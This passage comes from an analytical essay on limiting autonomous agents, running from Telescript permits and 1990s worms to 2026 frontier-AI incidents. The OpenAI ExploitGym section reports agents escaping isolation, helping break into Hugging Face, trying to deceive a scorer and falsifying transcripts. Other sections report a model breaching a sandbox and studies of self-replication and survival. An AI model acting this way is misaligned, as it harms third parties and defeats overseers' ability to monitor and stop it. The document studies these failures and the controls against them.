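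An agent can also restrict itself, as White showed with a sample program for a shopping agent. The agent travels to a warehouse, waits for a product to become cheap enough, and returns home to report the price. Before it leaves, it gives itself a temporary permit for 90% of its allotted time and computation. If the agent exceeds this permit, the system notifies it instead of destroying it, so it can use the remaining 10% to get home.

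White's warehouse cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of each month. Suppose the product costs $100, the user wants it for $86 or less, and she gives the agent a lifetime of 60 days. The price falls to $95, then $90.25, then $85.74, so the agent has to wait for three cuts. Its temporary permit expires after 54 days, which can include at most two cuts. The agent returns to the user six days before its lifetime ends and reports that it ran out of time. This result is disappointing, but it is better for the user than getting no report at all.

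The reserve works only if the designer includes it and the hosts allow the agent enough time. White's agent calculates the 90% from its home permit. If the warehouse allows visitors only 50 days, the warehouse will destroy the agent four days before its warning is due. A more careful designer would have the agent reread its permit on arrival, which Telescript allowed.

White's sample program also has no way to recall the agent. To protect its report, the agent refuses all meeting requests from other agents, so the user cannot send a second agent to stop it. A designer could have used Telescript's communication between distant agents to add a recall command. Without one, a user who changes her mind has to wait for the agent to return or reach the end of its permitted lifetime.

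### What permits cannot do

Another of White's imaginary agents arranges Friday evenings for a couple named Mary and Paul. It waits in the electronic marketplace for most of the week. Every Friday it picks a romantic comedy, orders a pizza for two, charges both to Mary's Visa card and reminds the couple of their date.

If Mary and Paul separate, the agent will go on ordering pizza for two and reminding both of them to meet, because its permit still allows these acts. A permit limits what an agent can do and how much it can consume, but does not record whether the user still wants the result. A shorter lifetime would help a little, since Mary would have to renew the arrangement every few months and might remember to cancel it.

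Permits also apply to one act at a time, but harm may come from a sequence of acts that are each acceptable. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with models that work unattended for hours, days or weeks. Many safety controls block an action or prompt the user to approve it. OpenAI concluded that checking each action was no longer enough to track such a model's overall goal.

A permit also cannot protect an agent from a dishonest host operator. A host has to read an agent's instructions to run them, so its operator could look up the shopping agent's target price and charge exactly that. The operator could also copy Mary's card number or prevent the agent from leaving. Telescript offered some protection, because places had permits too, and a region's honest operator could use them to restrain a dishonest shop. An agent could also avoid operators its user did not trust. But neither precaution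 works if a trusted operator is dishonest and runs the computer that enforces the permits.

### Security assumptions that mobile code overturned

Protecting an agent from the computer running it was a new problem, because computer security had mostly been about protecting computers from people. In *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems*, Chess listed the assumptions behind the older approach and explained why each failed for programs that move between computers.

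The most important assumption of traditional systems was that a program acts for the person who runs it. When a program tries to open a file, such a system checks whether that user may open it. This works if the user intends what the program does, but a program from elsewhere may use her rights to do things she doesn't intend. Chess concluded that a system may need to treat different actions by the same user differently. Even a computer with only one user needs protection, because the programs she runs can be dangerous.

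Ash, the agent that wiped its own mail set-up, violated this assumption without moving to another computer. A check of its owner's rights would have allowed the reset, even though he never intended it.

Mobile programs could come from strangers and arrange their own transmission, which contradicted two other assumptions. Security experts had assumed that nearly all software came from known and generally trusted suppliers, and that programs rarely moved between organisations' computers and did so only when people sent them. Mobile programs could also run on many operating systems, so the operating system could no longer be the only safeguard. The software that interpreted their instructions had to enforce limits too, as Telescript's did.

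The standard advice had been to stop programs from running on arrival and to make it hard for users to run programs they received over a network. Chess thought mobile code was becoming too popular for security experts to keep simply forbidding it. He had helped to design systems for mobile code himself. *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing* (Chess, Grosof and colleagues, 1995) described a framework for agents that would roam among servers until they finished their tasks, and presented it as a way to build secure applications on large public networks.

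Two years later, Chess (1997) was more cautious about systems already in use. In *The Future of Viruses on the Internet*, he reported that Java and ActiveX, two technologies for running programs from the Web, had contained bugs that let untrusted programs do forbidden things. He saw no reason to think that anyone had found the last such bug. He also wrote that it would be foolish to assume that well-meaning people would always find the bugs before attackers used them.

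### Whether safe limits make an agent useless

Chess noticed that limits can also weaken without a bug, because people relax them. Java programs that arrived by mail could not open a user's files or make network connections. This was good for security but "bad for function", and designers were easing the restrictions as users came to expect more. He also expected people who often received harmless macros (small programs inside documents) to turn off the warnings about them.

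Karnow put the objection more strongly when he argued that constraints would ruin a system like his imaginary air traffic controller. It can be set out as follows:

1. A limit makes an agent safe only if it rules out every act that could do serious harm.
2. An agent's most useful acts, such as spending money, changing files and sending messages, can do serious harm.
3. Therefore a limit that makes an agent safe also rules out its most useful acts.

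For limits on quantity, the first premise is mostly false. Such a limit allows an act but restricts how much of it the agent can do. If a shopping agent normally uses 200 units of computation, a limit of 1,000 will stop it if it repeats the same step for ever. The limit will interfere only with an unusually long job, such as waiting for a third price cut, and the user can raise it for that job. Similarly, a user who gives an agent $100 to spend can lose at most $100.

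These limits are weak against harm that takes very few resources. An agent can delete a file or reveal a password in a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the user or host has to deny the agent the right to do it, and how much that hampers the agent depends on its task. An agent that compares camera prices does not need to delete files. In White's warehouse, visiting agents could read the catalogue but not change it, which was all a shopper needed. An agent hired to reorganise an office's records needs the right to change and delete them, so the risk is harder to avoid.

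The objection is strongest for limits that require judgement, such as "delete only the files that nobody needs". No permit could enforce this rule, because someone or something has to decide which files people need. A person could approve every deletion, but then the agent would no longer work unattended. Otherwise, the agent has to decide for itself, and the limit is only as reliable as the agent's judgement.

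Another program can monitor the agent and raise an alarm when it does something suspicious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described such monitoring and put the computing power it requires at roughly 20% of that needed to run the monitored models. This is a substantial overhead, but the models remain useful. The larger problem is that the monitor can also make mistakes, so it reduces the danger but does not eliminate it.

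Karnow's objection therefore does not justify releasing an agent without limits. A user can nearly always accept a limit on the agent's time, computation or spending, and can withhold rights that its task does not require. Limits are harder to choose for agents that have broad rights and tasks that require judgement.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

White wrote that a Telescript agent "can discern its capabilities but cannot increase them". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tested a similar expectation on a far larger scale.

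OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, found that OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another completely. Some agents received impossible exercises by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service and started leaving messages there.

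About 1,200 agents joined in, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, although they recognised this was outside their assigned tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

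The limits failed partly because they applied to each agent separately. The agents left messages through their ordinary access to the shared service, so a permit that allowed this access would also have allowed the messages. Together they achieved things that none could have done alone. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. A Telescript region could restrict the number of agents inside it, but permits provided no way to detect that hundreds of them were working on a forbidden project.

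OpenAI's monitoring was also weak. In August the company acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on models that its own staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It also had earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, according to a separate summary by Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

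The agents also tried to interfere with observation. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These passages were small and easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt wrote that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But if an agent can falsify a record to fool a scorer, that record is less reliable for everyone who reads it, so an operator needs records that the agent cannot alter.

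The attack began on 11 July and subsided after many of the agents' runs stopped early the next day. Wijk and colleagues did not know why so many had stopped at once, so its end is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had it under control.

Writers in the 1990s worried that an agent's user, designer and host would be strangers with different interests. OpenAI had all three roles in these tests and could have set any limit, watched any agent and stopped any run. Its failure shows that one organisation can have all this control and still not use it well enough. Hugging Face became another host without agreeing, and had no say in how OpenAI limited the agents.

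The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledged that the models had got past controls intended to isolate them, but added that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills fully.

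The incident is evidence against assuming that an agent will give up when it meets a limit. White's shopping agent goes home when it exceeds its temporary permit because its designer wrote that instruction. Many of OpenAI's agents treated the limit as another problem to solve in pursuit of their goal. The incident does not prove that Telescript's permits would have failed, since a Telescript agent could use only the instructions of one special language. OpenAI's agents could write and run their own programs, which gave them many more ways to look for a gap.

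In a separate case, OpenAI described a model that tried to upload its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site, from an environment that blocked outside access. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in the environment, found one and uploaded the work. Earlier models had given up. Confinement that has worked for years can therefore fail against a more persistent model, even if nobody has changed the confinement.

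### OpenAI's later measures

OpenAI responded by strengthening all three kinds of control. Immediately after the incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with Internet access, then allowed them to resume case by case. It also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. By OpenAI's account, it removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its networks so that reaching the Internet would take more than one break-in.

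In October OpenAI went further and said that its most advanced models would no longer have Internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This makes training harder, since a model that cannot use the live Internet has to practise on substitutes. But the limit applies only to training, so it does not prevent customers from using a finished model online.

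OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed what they found, including escapes from reinforced virtual machines, new routes to the Internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The last of these resembles the fault behind the July incident. Chess was right to expect more bugs, and OpenAI searched for them before its agents could exploit them outside a test. Such a search cannot prove that no flaws remain.

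In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed a check on its own decisions, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. It described a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as an aspiration. Even a less rigorous document would require someone to state in advance which limits the company was relying on, and investigators could later compare that statement with what happened.

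In August, OpenAI set two targets for observation. Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the agent's work.

The company still needed a reliable way to carry out such a decision. Olivier (2026) reported in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an earlier alert had not led to the expected stop. In November OpenAI announced a central system that tracks all the work its models do on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system breaks down. Telescript's lifetime limit likewise ended a forgotten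 agent without anyone having to act.

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under the August targets, an hour could pass before staff ordered a pause, long enough for the agents to post more than 500 messages and files at their average July rate. A faster halt would also have made little difference while nobody was watching the right runs.

OpenAI has since removed the human delay in one case. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) described an automatic stop for any training job in which the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the Internet. This is a good trigger because a model in training is never supposed to reach the Internet, so nobody has to judge whether it had a good reason. Agents that OpenAI's staff and customers use often have legitimate reasons to go online, so the company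 still needs slower methods for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly emphasized containment during research, and testing and monitoring once staff begin to use a model.

In one respect, OpenAI's agents are easier to stop than Telescript's would have been. A Telescript agent ran on a stranger's computer, where its user could not switch it off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on distant computers, but the models directing them ran on computers OpenAI controlled, much as a web robot runs on its operator's machine. OpenAI can therefore stop such agents without help from the owners of the distant computers. Stopping an agent does not recover data it has already taken or repair damage it has done, and it works only if no copy is running on somebody else's computer.

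## Agents that copy themselves

Replication can take away the advantage OpenAI had in running its agents' models on its own computers. Stopping a program that copies itself requires finding every copy, because a single remaining copy can start the spread again.

Unlike a worm or a virus, an agent that creates helpers may not be copying itself. If a ticket agent starts a second agent to check prices at another theatre, the helper has a smaller task and ends once it has reported back. But if the helper can do everything its parent can, including create helpers, then creating it is no different from copying. Problems can also multiply without copying, as happened when a Usenet program began answering its own messages.

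David Chess of IBM Research thought mobile-agent systems could keep out viruses fairly easily. A virus cannot spread from agent to agent if the system forbids agents to alter each other's code, and nobody had found a good reason to allow such changes. Worms were harder to exclude because it is often useful for one agent to create another.

### Scale, persistence and consent

Copying changes the moral position of whoever releases a program, first because it multiplies mistakes. The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev pointed out in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994) that a virus can reach a type of computer that did not exist when its author wrote it, so the author cannot have tested it there. If the author later finds a bug, replacing all the faulty copies is very hard. The author can easily foresee that any fault will be repeated many times, even if they cannot predict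 which computers will suffer.

Copies can also outlast their author's interest in them. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995) reports that the Jerusalem virus was still one of the most commonly reported viruses in the world in 1994, seven years after it began spreading. Researchers traced another virus, Den Zuk, to a radio amateur in Indonesia, who immediately admitted writing it. Accepting responsibility did not stop the copies, which were still spreading six years after the virus was released.

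An agent's copies usually run on computers whose owners never agreed to have them. According to Dibbell, most viruses in circulation were designed to do no damage. They were still expensive, and Bontchev thought that the time and money people spent removing viruses far exceeded the value of the data that viruses destroyed. Hellraiser eventually stopped writing viruses because he decided it was wrong to "pollute" other people's systems, even with a harmless program. His reason applies whatever the cost, because a computer's owner is entitled to decide what runs on it and even a harmless virus takes that decision away.

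### The worms at Xerox

The first programs called worms were meant to be useful, and they ran with the cooperation of the people whose machines they used. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) described several they had built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a network. Many Altos stood idle at night, running a memory test, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them together as one large computer.

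Each worm consisted of segments, one per machine, and each segment stored the number of machines the worm was supposed to occupy. To add a machine, a segment sent a message to check whether another Alto was idle. If it was, the segment sent it a request to restart and load a program over the network, then supplied a copy of itself as the program. The segments sent one another regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and selected one segment to find a replacement.

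A segment could not force its way into a machine, because the Alto's design did not let anyone take control of a running program over the network. Users could reclaim their machines at any time by restarting them. Shoch and Hupp also omitted the software needed to write to a local disk, in case someone had left a disk in an idle machine.

One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they had requested and kept working even if one of its machines failed. A third divided the work of drawing an animation among several machines. The most practical worm tested the network by loading a program onto as many as 120 machines and having each exchange data with all the others.

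One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. In the morning they found dozens of Altos that had apparently crashed. If anyone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted while moving between machines, so that every new segment failed as it started and the surviving segments kept trying to replace the failed ones. Nobody could tell where the surviving segments were, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

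Shoch and Hupp had prepared for something like this. They used a separate control program to send a message over the network that stopped every segment of the worm, whatever else it was doing. This left about 100 dead machines around the building, but the harm was small because each machine worked again once somebody restarted it by hand.

This stop message worked under favourable conditions. One organisation ran all the machines, the message could reach every segment, and the segments still responded to it even though at least one copy was probably corrupt. If the corruption had damaged the stop instructions, someone would have had to track down the remaining segments by hand.

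The incident also exposed a weakness in the limit on the worm's size. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm should have, but relied on reports from the other segments to count how many it did have. Shoch and Hupp gave the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If someone disconnects the middle of the cable for a while, each segment stops receiving reports from the other and starts a replacement. When the connection returns, there are two worms of two segments each, although each worm is within the limit of two.

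Shoch and Hupp responded by making the segments exchange more information and making a segment shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. This was the better safeguard because it did not depend on the worm's own count. They reported that after the initial tests their worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. Bontchev, however, wrote that runaway worms forced them to end their experiments.

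### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that entered computers by exploiting flaws in common network programs and by guessing passwords. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) wrote that the Internet then had 60,000 computers. The worm infected about 6,000 of them, by the usual rough estimate. Many computers ran so many copies that they could do nothing else, though the worm did not destroy files.

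Morris had tried to prevent this by having the worm check whether a computer already had a copy before installing another, according to the federal appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991). He worried that administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he programmed the worm to install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes.

If the worm had never copied itself onto a computer that answered yes, each of the 60,000 computers could have had at most one copy. Because of the exception, there was no limit. A computer that received 70 enquiries after its first infection would gain about ten extra copies. Each of those would send out more enquiries, so other computers would gain copies faster too. Morris had underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer.

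When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The worm had congested the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Unlike Shoch and Hupp, Morris had no separate way to stop the copies.

According to the court, Morris wanted to show that computer network security was inadequate. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he appealed, arguing that the government had not proved he intended to cause any damage. The court held that the government had to prove only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, which he did. It did not have to prove that he intended the resulting losses, which ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

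Morris also argued that he had permission to use some of the computers on the network and had merely exceeded it. The court rejected this, partly because he had used the mail program and another network service for a purpose unrelated to their intended function. Being able to reach a computer, or even having an account on it, does not give someone permission to put a worm there.

The ruling concerned one criminal statute, but its treatment of intent is also reasonable as a moral judgment. Morris did not want to overload anyone's computer, but he chose to enter computers without permission, and he weakened his own safeguard to make it harder for administrators to keep the worm out. People who take away others' choice to keep a program out have less excuse when they misjudge what it will do.

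Morris's aim of exposing poor security does little to excuse him either. In *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?*, Spafford (1990) examined the common justifications for break-ins and concluded that they are ethical only in extreme situations, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. Morris faced no emergency and could have reported the flaws.

### Cohen's case for beneficial viruses

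Fred Cohen, who in 1983 carried out the first experiments with computer viruses to be described in a scientific paper, thought that people had drawn too broad a conclusion from bad viruses. He defined a virus as a program that can "infect" other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. Nothing in that definition requires the program to be harmful. His case, as he put it in Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen* and elsewhere, runs roughly like this:

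1. Replication is a technique, and like other techniques it can serve good or bad purposes.
2. Some useful work has to be done on many computers, and a program that distributes itself saves people the labour of installing it on each one.
3. Such a program can do this work without harmful side effects.
4. Therefore some viruses are beneficial.

Cohen's main example was the maintenance virus. According to the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, such a virus would do jobs that system administrators otherwise do by hand, such as deleting old files, freeing disk space and checking for errors. Cohen told Alive that it was unethical to claim there were no benevolent viruses when people had seen published examples. He also said that other researchers had tried to keep him from getting grants because of his views.

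Bontchev accepted the first premise. He also accepted the conclusion under Cohen's formal definition of "virus", but thought the definition was far too broad. It covers a disk-copying program when it is on the disk being copied, and a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run) when it translates its own source code. The dispute was therefore partly about the definition and partly about whether a self-copying program could do anything useful that an ordinary program could not do more safely.

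### Bontchev's objections

Bontchev asked members of an online virus forum why they thought a beneficial virus was a bad idea, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. The table lists each objection, with an assessment of whether it still applies when the host has agreed to receive the copy.

| Objection | Reason | Does the host's consent answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | The author cannot choose where copies go | Yes, if copies go only where they have consent |
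| Recognition | Antivirus software may not be able to tell good viruses from bad | Partly; the host still has to identify the program |
| Wasted resources | Copies use storage, memory and processing time | For the host's own resources, but not for the network's |
| Bug containment | It is hard to find and repair every faulty copy | No |
| Compatibility | A copy may disable other software | Partly; the host can check beforehand |
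| Effectiveness | An ordinary program could do the same job | No |
| Unauthorised changes | Changing other people's data without permission is wrong and often illegal | Yes |
| Copyright and ownership | Changing a program may void the user's rights or technical support | Partly; she can accept losing support but cannot waive the maker's copyright |
| Misuse | An attacker can add harmful code to a good virus | No |
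| Responsibility | Malicious authors will cite good viruses as an excuse | No |
| Trust | Users fear losing control of their computers | Mostly |
| Bad name | People will reject anything called a virus | No |

The copyright objection came from a real case. A lawyer with poor eyesight used software that displayed documents in large type. His computer caught a fairly harmless virus, and the software's maker refused to help him until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the program from clean disks.

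If a computer's owner agrees to receive a copy of a program, that removes the main moral objection, which is that someone is using or changing another person's computer without permission. Consent does not make the program safe or useful. The owner may agree to receive a faulty copy, and may be unable to tell that an attacker has altered it.

Asking for consent can also do harm. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that urgently has to run a program to keep a patient alive. A virus interrupts to ask whether it may infect the program, nobody is there to answer, and the patient dies. He proposed that hosts should ask for the virus instead. An administrator who wanted one would publish a signed invitation, and the nearest distributor would send the virus only if the invitation was valid. The virus would prove its identity with a digital signature before installing itself. The administrator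 could later send it a signed order to terminate, and the producer could send it signed updates.

This scheme deals with several objections that consent alone does not, including misuse and bug containment. A company could still send its customers malicious code, but the customers could prove where it came from. Bontchev admitted that the scheme depended on a reliable way of distributing cryptographic keys, which did not yet exist.

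### Whether the maintenance virus was worth having

Cohen's maintenance virus already had some of these safeguards. It ran only on computers where the administrator had created a particular file as an invitation, and it killed any offspring that did too little work. Bontchev gave Cohen credit for this but objected that the virus checked only the name of the invitation file and did nothing to prove its own identity, so an attacker could easily change it. The virus was also unnecessary, because each computer could already delete its own temporary files on a schedule, and sending copies around the network to do so only added work.

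That second fault is a serious problem for Cohen's argument. His second premise compares a self-copying program with a person installing software by hand, but the fair comparison is with the best ordinary program. IT World Canada's *Viruses* noted that grid computing, which uses idle computers for large calculations, has much in common with Cohen's idea, except that users authorise each contribution. They get the benefit without accepting a program that spreads to other computers on its own.

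Bontchev did find one job that suited replication, which was updating antivirus software at a company with thousands of PCs. New versions come out about once a month, and technicians who update each PC by hand may not finish before the next version arrives. Users ignore reminders to do it themselves. He described software that checks each PC when it connects to the company's network, offers to copy the new version onto it, and denies it access if the user refuses. By Cohen's definition this software is a virus, because it copies parts of itself to other computers.

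The user's consent is limited here, because a user who refuses may be unable to work. But the company owns the network and can set conditions for using it. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) said that antivirus companies had come to distribute updates roughly the way Bontchev described.

Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, explained why this success does little to support the idea of a good worm. Good software distribution gives users a choice, lets them adjust the installation and makes removal easy, but each of these makes a worm spread less well. A worm spreads best when it is small, quiet and hard to stop, which Schneier considered bad qualities in software distribution. Bontchev's invited virus is acceptable largely because it lacks the qualities that make a worm effective.

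Some people have released self-copying programs without asking computer owners for permission. *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* (Seltzer, 2008) describes Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers through a known security flaw to repair it. Its purpose was better than that of most worms, and owners who had neglected to install the repair may have been putting other people at risk. But they had not agreed to let a stranger change their computers, and would not know whom to call if the repair caused a fault.

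Cohen was right that replication is not bad in itself, as the worms at Xerox had already shown, but most of the proposed beneficial viruses would have been better without replicating, as Bontchev argued. Neither point justifies putting copies on a stranger's computer without permission.

### Chess on offspring and immortal programs

Requiring an invitation lets a host decide whether to accept a copy. The designers of an agent system also have to limit the total number of copies, including those on hosts that accept any visitor. Chess of IBM Research proposed either a charge for offspring, which had to be in a scarce currency, or a limit on the total number of an agent's descendants across all generations.

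He also described programs that survive without doing anything useful. A "weed" uses so few resources that removing it may not be worth the effort. A "freeloader" uses a host's resources without paying, perhaps by exploiting a free service or a charge too small for the host to collect. A freeloader that becomes effectively immortal is a "Flying Dutchman", after the legendary ghost ship. It might move from host to host, using too little on each for anyone to bother killing it, or start a copy of itself elsewhere just before it is due to end.

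Chess did not think that one such program would do much damage. Hosts could tolerate a few, as shops tolerate people who come in to get out of the rain and may buy something. But a large number of these programs could waste a lot of resources, and he expected hosts to need monitoring programs to find and terminate them. By then the person who started the first copy might be hard to find or might not know that any copies were left.

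### Why a lifetime limit does not limit a family

The Flying Dutchman shows that limits designed for a single agent, such as the caps in a Telescript permit, can fail when agents have offspring. Suppose that every agent may live for one day and use 1,000 units of computation. Just before its day ends, it makes two copies, and each copy receives its own full set of the same limits. Starting with one agent, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> agents after *n* days. After twenty days there are 1,048,576, even though every agent has stayed within its limits.

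If each agent makes only one copy, the population stays at one but never dies out. Limiting each agent to two offspring would not help either, because these agents already have two each.

Now suppose that the first agent receives 1,000 units for itself and all its descendants. Making a copy uses 10 units, and a parent must divide the rest between its copies. If it makes two copies at once, it uses 20 units and gives each copy (1,000 − 20) / 2 = 490. Each of those can make two copies with 235 units apiece, and so on. The table assumes that the agents do no other work.

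| Day | Agents with fresh limits | Units available to them | Agents sharing one allowance | Units each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 490 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 4 | 235 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 8 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 16,000 | 16 | 43.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,000 | 32 | 11.875 |
| 6 | 64 | 64,000 | 0 | – |

On the fifth day no agent in the second family has enough units to make two more copies, so the family dies out if each agent must make two. If each of the 32 agents makes one copy instead, that copy will have less than 2 units and cannot reproduce. No other way of dividing the allowance can produce a large family, because 1,000 units are enough for at most 100 copies. The family also cannot use more than 1,000 units in total, however many members it has.

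Copying must use up some of the family's computing allowance. Otherwise the family could split the allowance into ever smaller shares and keep growing in number, though not in the total computation it used. The agents must also be unable to add to the allowance. If they can earn money or steal computing time, the family is limited only by what it can obtain, which may be a great deal.

Someone other than the agents has to count the copies and limit their number. The Xerox worm and the Morris worm each contained a rule against having too many copies, but relied on the copies to apply it. The Xerox segments could miscount, and Morris's worm was programmed to ignore some of the answers when it checked for other copies. A limit kept by the host or the network works even if the copies miscount or ignore the rule, but only where someone enforces it.

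### Testing whether AI agents can replicate

An AI agent that depends on a large language model is harder to copy than a 1990s worm, because a complete copy includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and needs a computer powerful enough to run them. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was a separate program, not a copy of the model.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tested how close models were to copying themselves in full. It divided the problem into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. The first and last resemble the conditions Chess had identified, because an agent that can obtain its own money and computing power has no fixed allowance, and one that can keep itself running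 may become a Flying Dutchman.

RepliBench contained 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the groups when allowed ten attempts at each task, and on nine when given the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat, though they were improving rapidly.

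These tests measured the steps separately, so a model that passed most of them might still have failed to carry out the whole sequence. But an agent that lacked one ability could still replicate if a person helped it with that step. The scores are also a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, because much more capable models have appeared since the tests were run.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, set a more demanding standard. It defined self-replication as a model deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. It also included a scenario in which the model faced repeated threats of termination, and looked for signs that it was acting to survive. Unlike RepliBench, which measured what a model can do when asked, this scenario tested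 what it will try to do under pressure.

Blame depends partly on whether a person ordered the copying. If a person orders an agent to copy itself and the copies do harm, her role is much like Morris's. If an agent copies itself unasked to avoid being shut down, the designer and the operator have to explain why they released it and what they knew about this tendency.

Seven of the thirteen models that Liu and colleagues examined were open, meaning that anyone could download the weights. An agent running on such a model can copy itself without stealing anything. Its designer also can't recall the model, just as the programmer who wrote the Den Zuk virus couldn't recall it.

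In October 2026 Anthropic published research titled *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*. If models can do this, guarding large datacentres will not be enough to contain them. They could also run on smaller computers whose owners don't know they are there, as the viruses of the 1990s did.

### One responsible person for every copy

The limits that Chess suggested control the number of copies but do not determine who is responsible for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a system for assigning that responsibility, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would tie each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons, meaning people or organisations that can hold legal duties. The agent would carry its legal terms in a form that computers can check each time it acts,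 and its authority to act could be revoked.

Their definition of an AI agent expressly includes an agent that another agent has created, "including a copy of itself", and a system of several agents acting together. Copying would therefore not take an agent outside the rules. The obvious way to apply this is to treat each copy as acting under the same person as its parent, because otherwise an agent could lose its connection to that person just by copying itself. If a user's ticket agent made ten copies and the seventh bought the wrong seats, the user could not avoid responsibility by saying that she had started only the original agent.

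This goes further than the law did in Morris's case, where the court had to judge only the person who released the worm. It would also make a person answer for copies she did not know about. That is fair if she allowed her agent to reproduce and could have limited it. It is harder to justify if a thief copied the agent, or if it escaped despite careful precautions. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open legal question whether the person responsible for an agent that coordinates a swarm should be strictly liable for the swarm. They warn that this risk may discourage people from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure it.

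A shared allowance would help with this, because an insurer can price cover for 100 copies with a fixed budget much more easily than for a family of unknown size. Registration alone does not set this limit. Someone might be the registered person for a million copies and accept responsibility for all of them without having the money to pay for the harm they do.

Unregistered agents are the larger difficulty. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and fear that unregistered agents able to replicate could contribute to broad economic instability. They want organisations to admit only registered agents. This would work somewhat like Bontchev's invitations, since few organisations would deal with a copy that lacked a valid registration. But a worm like Morris's spreads without permission. Revoking an agent's registration ends its authority to act for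 someone, but the program can keep running on any computer that does not check registration.

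## Agents that evolve

Copying alone only produces more of the same program. If the copies vary and some leave more copies than others, the population changes, and its members may come to behave in ways that nobody wrote into the first program. A person whose agent did harm after many generations could then argue that nobody wrote the harmful behaviour.

### Breeding a news filter

Sheth and Maes (1993), in *Evolving agents for personalized information filtering*, described a small population of programs that picked articles for a reader from Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups. In *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering* (1994), Beerud Sheth, a student of Maes's at MIT, explained how one such system, Newt, worked.

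A Newt agent contained a population of profiles, each covering a small part of the user's interests. A profile listed newsgroups to search and gave weights to words, authors and places. Newt worked as follows:

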